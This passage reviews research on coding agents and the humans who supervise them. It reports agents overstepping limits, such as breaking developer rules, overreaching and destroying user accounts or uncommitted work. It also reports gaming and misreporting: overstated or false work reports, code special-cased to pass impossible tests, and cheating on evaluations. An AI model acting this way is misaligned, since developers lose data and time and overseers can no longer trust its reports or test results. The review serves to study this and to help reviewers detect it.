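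The researchers define misalignment as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and write up every such episode, with quotations as evidence. The model then checked each write-up against its quotations and rejected almost half of the 29,896, leaving 16,118. It most often rejected a write-up for claiming that the agent hadn't done something, when the agent might have done it outside the log. It rejected others because the developer had never complained about the behaviour they described as a fault.

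Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. They also read 30 whole sessions and found that the model had caught most of the genuine episodes. As a check, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 sessions, and it found a similar number of episodes of similar kinds.

By this stricter method, breakdowns are much less common than pushback. Tang and colleagues found about 13 episodes per 100 user turns in editor sessions and 5 per 100 at the command line. Most of their command-line sessions came from SWE-chat's April release, for which they cite a pushback rate of 41%. That is about eight times their own command-line rate, probably because the two studies counted different things. One episode can include several complaints, pushback can come from a user's change of mind rather than the agent's failure, and the second check removed doubtful cases.

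### Seven forms of failure

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven forms. About 30% of episodes fit more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The table's last column, which is not from their study, lists places where a reviewer could look for each form.

| Form | Share of episodes | What the agent does | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 38.33% | Breaks a rule the developer set | The developer's instructions, compared with the action log and diff |
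| Misread intent | 26.95% | Acts on a wrong interpretation of the request | The running program, used as its intended user would use it |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.58% | Misstates the status of its work | The log entry or check behind each claim |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | Writes incorrect code | Tests and the diff |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | Misunderstands the existing code or the cause of a problem | The original error, reproduced after the fix |
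| Overreach | 10.20% | Does more than the developer asked | The list of changed files and commands |
| Execution error | 2.87% | Runs a malformed command or uses the wrong target | The output of each command |

Many broken constraints are about how to do the work. One developer wanted a minimal change that would let a single database column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required. In a much more serious case, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent changed the settings, which recreated the store of user accounts, and the developer reported that this destroyed existing user data. A later change would have deleted the accounts again. Tang and colleagues write that the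 agent should have inferred the constraint in this case, so the category is somewhat broader than rules the developer stated.

When an agent misreads what a developer wants, it has usually made a reasonable guess. One developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled. The developer, who seems to have expected numbered pages or a "next" button, then asked how to get to the next page.

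In one case of inaccurate self-reporting, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that a feature was complete and working. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place, but the developer tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column it needed. Inaccurate self-reports account for a large share of the complaints but may affect few sessions. In a separate count cited by Baumann and colleagues, Transluce found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

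The smaller categories include mistakes that a reviewer could easily overlook. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, although the developer wanted landscape. Another agent, asked for more thorough tests, wrote one that failed because it wrongly expected the year 1961 where the existing function returned 1936. A third agent blamed a build failure on outdated settings and told the developer that the files named in the error message did not exist, but the same error came back on the next attempt.

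### What to check besides the code

Fewer than one episode in five involved faulty code, so a reviewer who looks only for bugs will miss most of what developers complain about. But the figures count only complaints, so bugs are probably more common than 17.82% suggests. Tang and colleagues point out that a developer may fix a small coding error in the editor without mentioning it, but is likely to object when the agent ignores an instruction. Defects that the developer never noticed are not counted at all. Reviewers should therefore do the other checks in addition to a full search for bugs.

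A reviewer can begin by listing the constraints in her messages and the project's instruction file, then checking each one. Good code gives little assurance that the agent followed them, since broken constraints and faulty code occurred in the same session only 0.71 times as often as chance would predict. To check a rule such as "don't deploy without asking me", she needs the action log.

She can then go through the changed files and ask which part of the request made each change necessary. If she can't find one, the agent may have overreached. Overreach and misread intent appeared in the same session 1.39 times as often as chance would predict, so an unexplained file is also a reason to check whether the agent misunderstood the task. Faulty code and inaccurate reports appeared together 1.20 times as often as chance would predict, so a false claim about one part of the work is some reason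 to test the rest more carefully.

Problems also tend to persist from one session to the next. After a session with at least one episode of misalignment, the next session in the same project had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Execution errors were especially likely to recur. For example, an agent working in PowerShell, a Windows command-line program, joined two commands with a symbol that its version did not accept. Correcting the command fixes only that instance, so adding a line to the instruction file may help prevent the error in later sessions. However, some projects are harder for agents, so the repetition doesn't prove that an uncorrected mistake caused the later one.

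### Causes, damage and repair

It is harder to tell from the logs why agents fail. The most common cause, at 36.49% of episodes, was that the agent did not follow a clear instruction, which mostly restates the failure. In another 26.85%, the researchers could not determine a cause. Two less common causes are more useful to know about because developers can address them. An ambiguous or incomplete request contributed to 15.36% of episodes, and developers can respond by specifying more. Acting before gathering enough information contributed to 11.11%, and developers can ask the agent to investigate before it edits. The labels for causes matched expert judgement only 72% of the time, compared with 84% for the seven forms.

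In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost time and trust but nothing was damaged. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, usually to the code. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote the project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet committed. Nine of the 11 affected the wider project or something outside it, such as a live service. The exact count is doubtful because severity was the hardest thing to label (64% agreement with experts), but Claude Opus 4.8 also rated fewer than 2% of its episodes as hard to reverse.

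Tang and colleagues warn against taking these figures as evidence that agents are safe without supervision, since developers were stopping mistakes before they spread. More of the damage extended beyond the code when agents were used from the command line, where they more often publish software and call outside services.

The researchers could see a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes, because developers rarely announce that something now works. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected; in 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. The last figure is a poor measure of how well agents find their own mistakes, because an episode counts only if the developer objected or corrected the agent. Mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed first are left out.

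### Fewer breakdowns, but more broken rules among them

The number of episodes per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. One likely reason is that agents improved. Another is that command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per turn, made up more of the data in later months.

Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach became a smaller share of episodes, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports became a larger one. The evidence is strongest for broken constraints, whose share rose significantly both in editors and at the command line. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both settings, but neither increase was statistically significant on its own. Because the total number of episodes fell, a larger share of broken constraints doesn't necessarily mean that agents break more of them than before.

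Tang and colleagues suggest that training may explain the change. AI developers can automatically reward code that passes its tests, but they find it harder to measure whether an agent followed a user's instructions or reported its work honestly. The logs aren't enough to test this explanation. If it is right, reviewers will need to spend a larger share of their time checking agents' compliance with instructions and the truth of their reports as the code improves.

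### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The public logs have too few users to show clearly how supervision changes with practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's own records of Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. People who face many requests tend to stop reading them closely, a problem Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users can also turn on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking.

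People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

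This is plausible, but the company acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention, and some of the increase in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they dislike. The most experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

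An interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake, either. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in SWE-chat, where Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%. They seem to have counted only questions asked through a dedicated tool, which would miss any in ordinary messages. If their figure is even roughly right, the agent will make most of its wrong assumptions without asking the user about them.

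## Whether an agent's report and its passing tests can be believed

Neither an agent's report of its work nor passing tests are reliable on their own. In a sample of real sessions, more than a third of reports contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Project maintainers who reviewed agents' changes that had passed a benchmark's tests would have rejected about half of them.

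### A real edit that fixed nothing

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' reports from SWE-chat sessions with the session logs. It opens with a developer whose server kept failing because its database lacked some tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and reported, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." (The indexers are parts of the program that read the tables.) The developer restarted the server and got the same errors.

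Only when the developer objected did the agent look at the routine again. The routine took instructions in SQL, the language that databases use, and handled them in chunks. It was discarding every chunk, because each one began with a comment, which is a note for human readers. A simplified chunk might look like this:

```
-- Saved checkpoints
CREATE TABLE checkpoints (id INTEGER, saved_at TEXT);
```

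The first line is the comment and the second creates the table. A routine that discards any chunk starting with "--" loses both lines, so it can finish without an error and create nothing.

Reading the diff would have confirmed only that the agent had added the new calls, not the report's claim about the tables. Restarting the server tested that claim, because the errors would have stopped if the tables existed. The agent could have checked by listing the database's tables before it reported.

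### False claims and unsupported claims

The claim about the tables was false. Yang and colleagues also count a claim as unfaithful if it is unsupported, meaning that it goes beyond the records in scope or certainty. An unsupported claim may still be true.

Suppose the shop owner's agent reports that the website and the mobile app now charge the same for delivery, but according to the log, it never opened the app's code. The claim is unsupported, and someone has to look at the app to find out whether it is also false. That check may be enough, but if the claim is false, the report needs correcting and the code probably needs fixing.

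In one case, an agent was investigating why an audio player was silent. Its report stated as fact that one component "doesn't carry audio data". The records showed only that there was no sound and that a helper agent had suggested this component as a possible cause. Later tests did not settle whether the explanation was right.

To judge whether a claim was unfaithful, the researchers looked for evidence against it, or for a specific part of it that the records did not establish. They did not call a claim unfaithful merely because the agent hadn't tested it.

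### Eleven kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues looked for clear cases among 1,221 inaccurate self-reports that Tang and colleagues had identified. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake, which left 395 claims. They could classify 339 of these. For the other 56, the records did not show what state the work had been in.

| Category | Kind of claim | Share of 339 claims | Example |
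|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Wrong quantity | 3.2% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks, but the folder held 10 |
| | Wrong account of an action | 3.8% | The agent listed a button among seven places where it had added a pop-up hint, but the button had none |
| | Wrong check result | 6.2% | The agent reported "All clean" from a line showing only that a check had run |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Wrong source | 0.9% | The agent said some page code came from one component, but it came from another |
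| | Wrong object | 3.8% | The agent edited a list on the settings page and reported the change on a different part of the site |
| | Wrong version | 3.5% | The agent said its fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated success (69.3%) | Incomplete work | 32.4% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| | Unhandled condition | 20.9% | The agent raised a limit on search results to 20,000, but the search page still asked for 100 |
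| | Partial result treated as proof | 16.5% | The agent called the table-creating routine and reported that the tables would exist |
| Faulty explanations (12.4%) | Unsupported cause | 7.4% | The agent blamed one audio component without isolating it |
| | Incorrect technical rule | 5.0% | The agent said a tool prints no closing message in trial mode, but the user had seen it print one |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit more than one kind.

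In these cases, the agents had often done real work and had evidence of something close to what they claimed. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. Another agent submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the old version, and the build containing the fix had not started. To catch this, a reviewer needed to ask which version was running during the health check, as well as whether there had been one.

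Overstated success may account for a smaller share of mistakes than it does in the table, because the cases include only mistakes that a user noticed. A feature that fails when the user tries it is much easier to notice than a wrong explanation of why an earlier version failed.

### More than a third of reports

Yang and colleagues sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions at random to estimate how common unfaithful reports are, taking one report from each session that contained any. Of the 435 reports within the study's scope, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels.

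The 37.24% includes reports that are accurate except for one wrong count, so it doesn't mean that agents misrepresent the outcome of a third of their tasks. Transluce's much lower figure for overselling, 1.8% of sessions, probably reflects a narrower definition. The 37.24% could also be too low, because the method ignores omissions and doesn't count a claim as unfaithful if the records could not settle it. Yang and colleagues did not apply the method to people's accounts of their own work, so it is unclear whether agents' reports are less faithful than people's.

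Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns and just under six minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times cover the agent's responses and commands but not the gap before each new user message, when the user may have been reading or testing, so they don't measure how much time users spent. Misreporting also didn't cause all of the extra work. In the case of the wrong repository, much of the follow-up was spent delivering the changes, which the agent would have had to do anyway, but because the agent had falsely reported "Done", the user had to discover that the changes still needed to be delivered.

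Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Some of that was presumably annoyance at software that still didn't work.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues built a tool called FaithDetector to make the same comparison automatically. It uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and works as follows.

1. It takes a complete work report and the part of the log that came before it. The researchers withhold everything afterwards, including any complaint from the user.
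2. It identifies the claims in the report that someone could check.
3. It compares each claim with the log, guided by the four categories. For a claim of success, it examines which conditions the agent actually tested. For a check result, it examines which version the check was run on.
4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the relevant passage from the report, the evidence and a reason.

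The researchers compared it with a baseline in which the same model received the same report and log, along with the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
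| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The first two rows are more useful to a reviewer. They and the matching figures for faithful claims imply that about 480 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector found about 420 of these and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful claims, while the baseline found about 290 and wrongly flagged nearly 80.

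In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but the baseline missed it. One of FaithDetector's mistakes was to reject a claim that installing a package had created a certain file, because the agent never confirmed that the file existed. The researchers had accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file.

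The result is promising, but the test was easier than real use in one respect because it excluded claims that couldn't be confirmed or refuted from the records. FaithDetector can't check those claims either, because it reads the log and doesn't run the program. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector, and that they didn't isolate how much of the improvement came from the taxonomy. They also haven't tested whether FaithDetector helps reviewers make better decisions.

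### What a passing test establishes

An agent may truthfully report that all tests pass and still give a reviewer false confidence. Jarmak distinguishes two ways this can happen. The check may not have run properly on the right version of the code, or it may have run properly but be one that bad work can also pass. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced examples of both in repairs by two small open models, Qwen3-Coder and Devstral Small 2.

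In one task, the agent's edit broke a function that the testing program needed in order to start. The agent claimed to have fixed the problem even though both requested test suites had stopped before reaching the relevant tests and the log showed no result for either.

The other example is harder to catch. Programs often hold output in memory for a while, and a "flush" command sends it on at once. In Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, one component had a flush command that did nothing, and the task was to make it work. The test did four things:

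1. Write "Working...".
2. Call the flush command.
3. Write "OK".
4. Check that a flush had reached the underlying output at some point.

The agent using Qwen3-Coder made every write trigger a flush but did not fix the flush command itself. The test still passed because the writes in steps 1 and 3 each caused a flush, and step 4 did not check what caused it. Gao then changed the test to clear the record after the first write, so that only the flush command could make it pass. Devstral's repair passed the revised test, but Qwen3-Coder's failed. Qwen3-Coder's repair also introduced a crash whenever the output accepted writes but had no flush command.

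Programmers often trust a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, since it has evidently detected some difference. This test did that for both the good repair and the bad one, so nobody could have used its result alone to tell them apart.

Gao also ran 128 trials in which models received information about a check and had to report what it established. They returned 122 usable verdicts, all correct. But in 16 of those responses the model misstated a fact, and in another 11 it claimed more than the evidence allowed. An agent can therefore report correctly whether a test passed and still misstate what the pass means.

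This study shows how such failures happen but doesn't estimate how often they do. Gao selected the 31 repair tasks because they suited the question, and larger models may make fewer of these mistakes. In several cases the project's wider set of existing tests caught the fault that the selected tests had missed, so it is worth running the full set.

### Tests that check very little

Passing tests that an agent wrote itself are often weak evidence that its code works. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 changes that agents had made to test files and found that 80.2% had weak or no explicit checks of the result. Such a test might run a delivery-fee function and confirm only that it doesn't crash, so it would pass even if the function charged everyone £400. An automatic classifier made these judgements and agreed with human labels 86.7% of the time. The 80.2% figure includes edits to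 existing files, which may already have contained better checks. Among newly created test files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the agent.

A reviewer can check whether a new test can detect the original problem by running it on the old code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) applied this check to accepted fixes that agents had written for slow software. For most of the fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. This is partly to be expected, because many tests check only whether a program gives the right answer, not how long it takes. But such tests provide no evidence that the fix made anything faster.

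The researchers measured 30 merged fixes with three sizes of workload, and 8 were slower than the original code at one of the sizes. In 14 of the 30, generated tests revealed a change in behaviour that the pull request's description had not mentioned. A reviewer would have had to compare the behaviour of the old and new code to find those changes, because checking each claim in the descriptions would not have revealed them.

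### Maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass

Benchmarks for coding agents usually count a task as solved if the agent's code passes a set of tests. One of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real issues from open-source projects. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study comparing the benchmark's automatic grading with the judgments of maintainers of those projects.

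Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, covering 95 issues, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with past decisions, so METR measured the agents against that 68% rather than 100%. Even by this lower standard, about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark.

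Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. Others were for breaking other parts of the code or failing to solve the original problem, which the tests were supposed to catch. The reasons differed between models. For example, Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

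The difference is larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR treats these estimates cautiously because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length.

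The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally respond to comments and try again, so METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of mergeable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the current rate may be quite different. However, METR told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

### Agents that write code to satisfy the test

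An agent can also pass a test by special-casing it, which means writing code that produces the expected answer for that test without solving the general problem. Researchers measure this with impossible tasks, which have tests that no correct solution can pass. If an agent passes, it is a sign that the agent wrote code just to satisfy the tests or changed the tests themselves.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave such tasks to three recent Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, so the behaviour did not consistently increase or decrease with model strength. Half of Sonnet's tasks had tests that contradicted each other, and it passed none of those. In the other half, a single test had the wrong expected answer, and Sonnet passed 43%. Every pass came from special-casing in the solution itself, so a reviewer who checked only that the agent hadn't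 edited the tests would have missed them all.

Earlier models had higher rates in Anthropic's own evaluations. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview took such shortcuts on 37.5% of impossible coding problems and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 45.0%. Instructing the models not to do this lowered the rates to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. The set-ups may differ, so these figures don't show how much newer models have improved. All the rates come from tasks designed to tempt the agent, and are probably much higher than a developer would see on tasks that have a proper solution.

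Ghosh's most useful finding for a supervisor is that the models disclosed their shortcuts when asked for a report. The sessions ended as soon as the tests passed, and by then Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned the shortcut in any of their 52 special-cased solutions. Mostly they had written no message at all. Ghosh then asked for a final report covering what the model had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The model named the special case in all 55 reports, including three by Haiku.

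This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that unfaithful claims are common. A likely explanation is that the models in Ghosh's study had deliberately written the special case and could easily describe it. The agent in the database example had apparently not noticed that its routine discarded everything, so asking it to disclose everything would not have helped. Asking an agent about shortcuts is worthwhile, but the reviewer still has to look for mistakes that the agent doesn't know about.

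### One model, three very different scores

Shortcuts can also make it hard to say how capable an agent is. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited faults in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

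| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It also says that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

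A team that compares agents by the share of tasks they complete could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Unless someone looks at how the agents got each task to pass, the agent that takes the most shortcuts may rank first.

### Whether training rewards confident reports

AI developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the behaviour in its highly rewarded attempts at tasks. Tang and colleagues suspect that the rewards mostly reflect whether the code works. If so, an honest report gets no more reward than an exaggerated one.

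Reasonable evidence suggests that test-based rewards can favour shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reviewed agents' behaviour on software tasks and found that they had retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of runs. The agents solved the task in 72.34% of those runs, 12.35% above the baseline. Training that rewards every pass would therefore reinforce retrieval along with genuine problem-solving. The comparison doesn't prove that retrieval caused the higher success rate, since solutions may be easier to find for easier tasks.

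The evidence about reports is less direct. Some training uses a language model as a judge, and a judge that reads the report might reward confidence. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Advani in which such judges relied on confident closing language. They also describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. This training clearly rewarded empty assurances, but they appeared in simulated tool output, not in a report of the model's own work. Judges also do not always favor persuasive language. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which persuasive answers with no relevant content won less than 1% of comparisons.

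No study described here compared otherwise identical coding agents trained with and without a reward for accurate reporting, which would be the most direct test of whether agents overstate their success because they lack that reward. It remains possible that agents simply assume a sensible-looking edit has solved the problem, as people also do, and stop before checking.

Rewarding agents for accurate reports could also cause problems. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. A faithful report would have said that the test with the stand-in passed and that nobody had yet tried the real program. But an agent penalised only for false claims could learn to avoid the penalty by not mentioning the test, which wouldn't help the developer. Yang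 and colleagues therefore propose scoring overstated, faithful and excessively cautious reports of the same work, so that only the faithful one scores well. They also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector such as theirs may learn to evade it.

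## Whether reviewers catch errors: controlled experiments

In experiments, people miss many of the errors in AI-written work when nothing draws attention to them, and they feel about as confident when wrong as when right. In the experiment closest to ordinary work with a coding agent, 36 programmers fixed a silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They did some extra checking in 65 cases, but about half the time nothing they ran or asked could have exposed the defect.

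### Six small tasks with planted defects

Dissanayake and colleagues ran this experiment as a follow-up to their interviews with regular AI users. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers. Each had a coding agent write six short functions that a gym's software might need. A written brief listed the requirements for each function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before they could hand in a function, it had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

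Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version of one function was correct, another had a silent defect that passed the checks, and the third had an obvious defect that failed them, with a comment pointing out the problem. The order varied between participants. One person did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 of a possible 72 cases.

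| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merges classes when one starts exactly as another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Find each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
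| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capital letters | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The defect participants found least often was a single wrong comparison. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so a class that ended at 10:00 and one that started then became one booking. This is the same kind of mistake as "greater than 50" in the delivery example. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on this task, compared with 6.1 on the refund task, so rushing alone does not explain why so few found the defect. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the six defects, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

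### Where 43 reviews failed

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to reconstruct how far each review got.

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Why some cases went no further |
|---|---|---|
| The function had a silent defect | 71 | 6 participants' reviews relied on the required checks alone |
| The participant did some extra checking | 65 | 23 included only generic checks |
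| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 addressed a different risk from the actual defect |
| A check produced diagnostic evidence | 35 | 5 participants' reviews missed what the result meant |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 4 ended without a successful fix |
| The participant resolved the defect | 26 | |

Participants resolved two more defects without a targeted check, bringing the total to 28. They resolved at least one of the two by reading the code and editing it directly.

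The refund task shows why the choice of check matters so much. The function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds as well. Here are three tests that a participant might have tried, with invented amounts:

| Charges for one member | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| £40 approved | £40 | £40 |
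| £40 approved, £15 cancelled | £40 | £40 |
| £40 approved, £40 refunded | £0 | £40 |

The first test is generic and would pass on almost any version of the function. The second checks one of the requirements, but it can't reveal this defect because the code correctly ignores cancelled charges. Only the third shows whether the defect is present. It takes no longer to run than the others, so the hard part is thinking of it. A participant could also have found the defect by reading the code that handles refunds.

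Participants resolved the defect in 26 of the 35 cases with diagnostic evidence and in 2 of the other 36. In 29 of the 43 failures, they never got as far as a check aimed at a particular risk. The boundaries between the stages are approximate because the researchers had to judge which checks were relevant, and two of them agreed on 75% of the sample they both classified. Silent reading also leaves little trace in a log, so some of the "generic" reviews may have included careful reading that found nothing.

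Checking was also common in the user study *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026). Of the 16 participants who had an AI write their code, 11 then examined it by hand.

Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants left the checking to the agent too. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. The researchers argue that this can be useful, depending on whether the person knows what the tests cover. Another participant noticed that the example supplied for the tag task had no differences in capitalization, tried an input that did, and found that the code failed.

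In five cases, a participant produced a result that exposed the defect but did not recognise it. This mistake is easy to make when a function returns a total, because £40 looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't worked out that the answer should be £0. Writing down the expected answer before running a test would help, although the experiment did not try this.

### Why people rarely look for a counterexample

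Developers who have too much code to read can instead review tests or other short statements of what the code should do. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well people do this in an online survey of 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Participants saw a series of short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. They assumed that the function was correct and judged whether the assertion described it correctly. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones.

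One function returned the items two lists had in common, sorted and without repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. In the incorrect assertion, the expected output was [1, 1], which kept the repeat from the first list. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, whereas 92% of those who saw a correct assertion about the same function recognised it as correct.

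Participants approved about 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But if a reviewer with these rates saw equal numbers of each, about 41% of the assertions they approved would be incorrect. Participants didn't always favour approval, since for one function about matching brackets, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one.

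Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they judged five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that broke it. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to look for an example that would reveal an error they don't already suspect. Intuition played some part in 12 of the 50 judgments, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

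The programmers did better when they could compare an assertion with the function's description one condition at a time. Doing this, one of them noticed that an assertion didn't require whole numbers. Reviewers of an agent's code could go through the request in the same way, looking for a test of each requirement. This should work well for ignored refunds, but it may not be enough for the class times, where the code has a comparison in the right place but uses the wrong symbol.

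### High confidence in wrong answers

After each task, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve a silent defect (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones, too small a difference to help much in deciding which changes need a second reviewer. In Kaufman and Murali's study, participants' average confidence was also about 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

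Explanations can raise confidence without improving judgment. Kaufman and Murali added plain-English comments to some assertions and found that, contrary to their expectation, even comments that matched the assertion exactly didn't help. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions made participants less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than no comment did (4.25 compared with 3.99). An agent's work report can similarly leave out something important even if every sentence in it is true. The evidence for the effect on accuracy is only moderately strong, though, and a one-sentence comment on a single line of code is much simpler than a work report.

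Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better guide to whether they had resolved a defect. Dissanayake and colleagues found an average thoroughness rating of 4.14 out of 5 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. Of the sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, ten gave the higher rating to the one they resolved. But participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

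Successful reviews also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Part of that difference is the time participants spent fixing the defects they found and testing the fixes. Kaufman and Murali's participants had nothing to fix, but they still took longer to identify an incorrect assertion (123 seconds on average) than to accept one by mistake (97 seconds). A very quick approval is therefore some reason to look again, though a slow one gives little assurance, as the class-times task shows.

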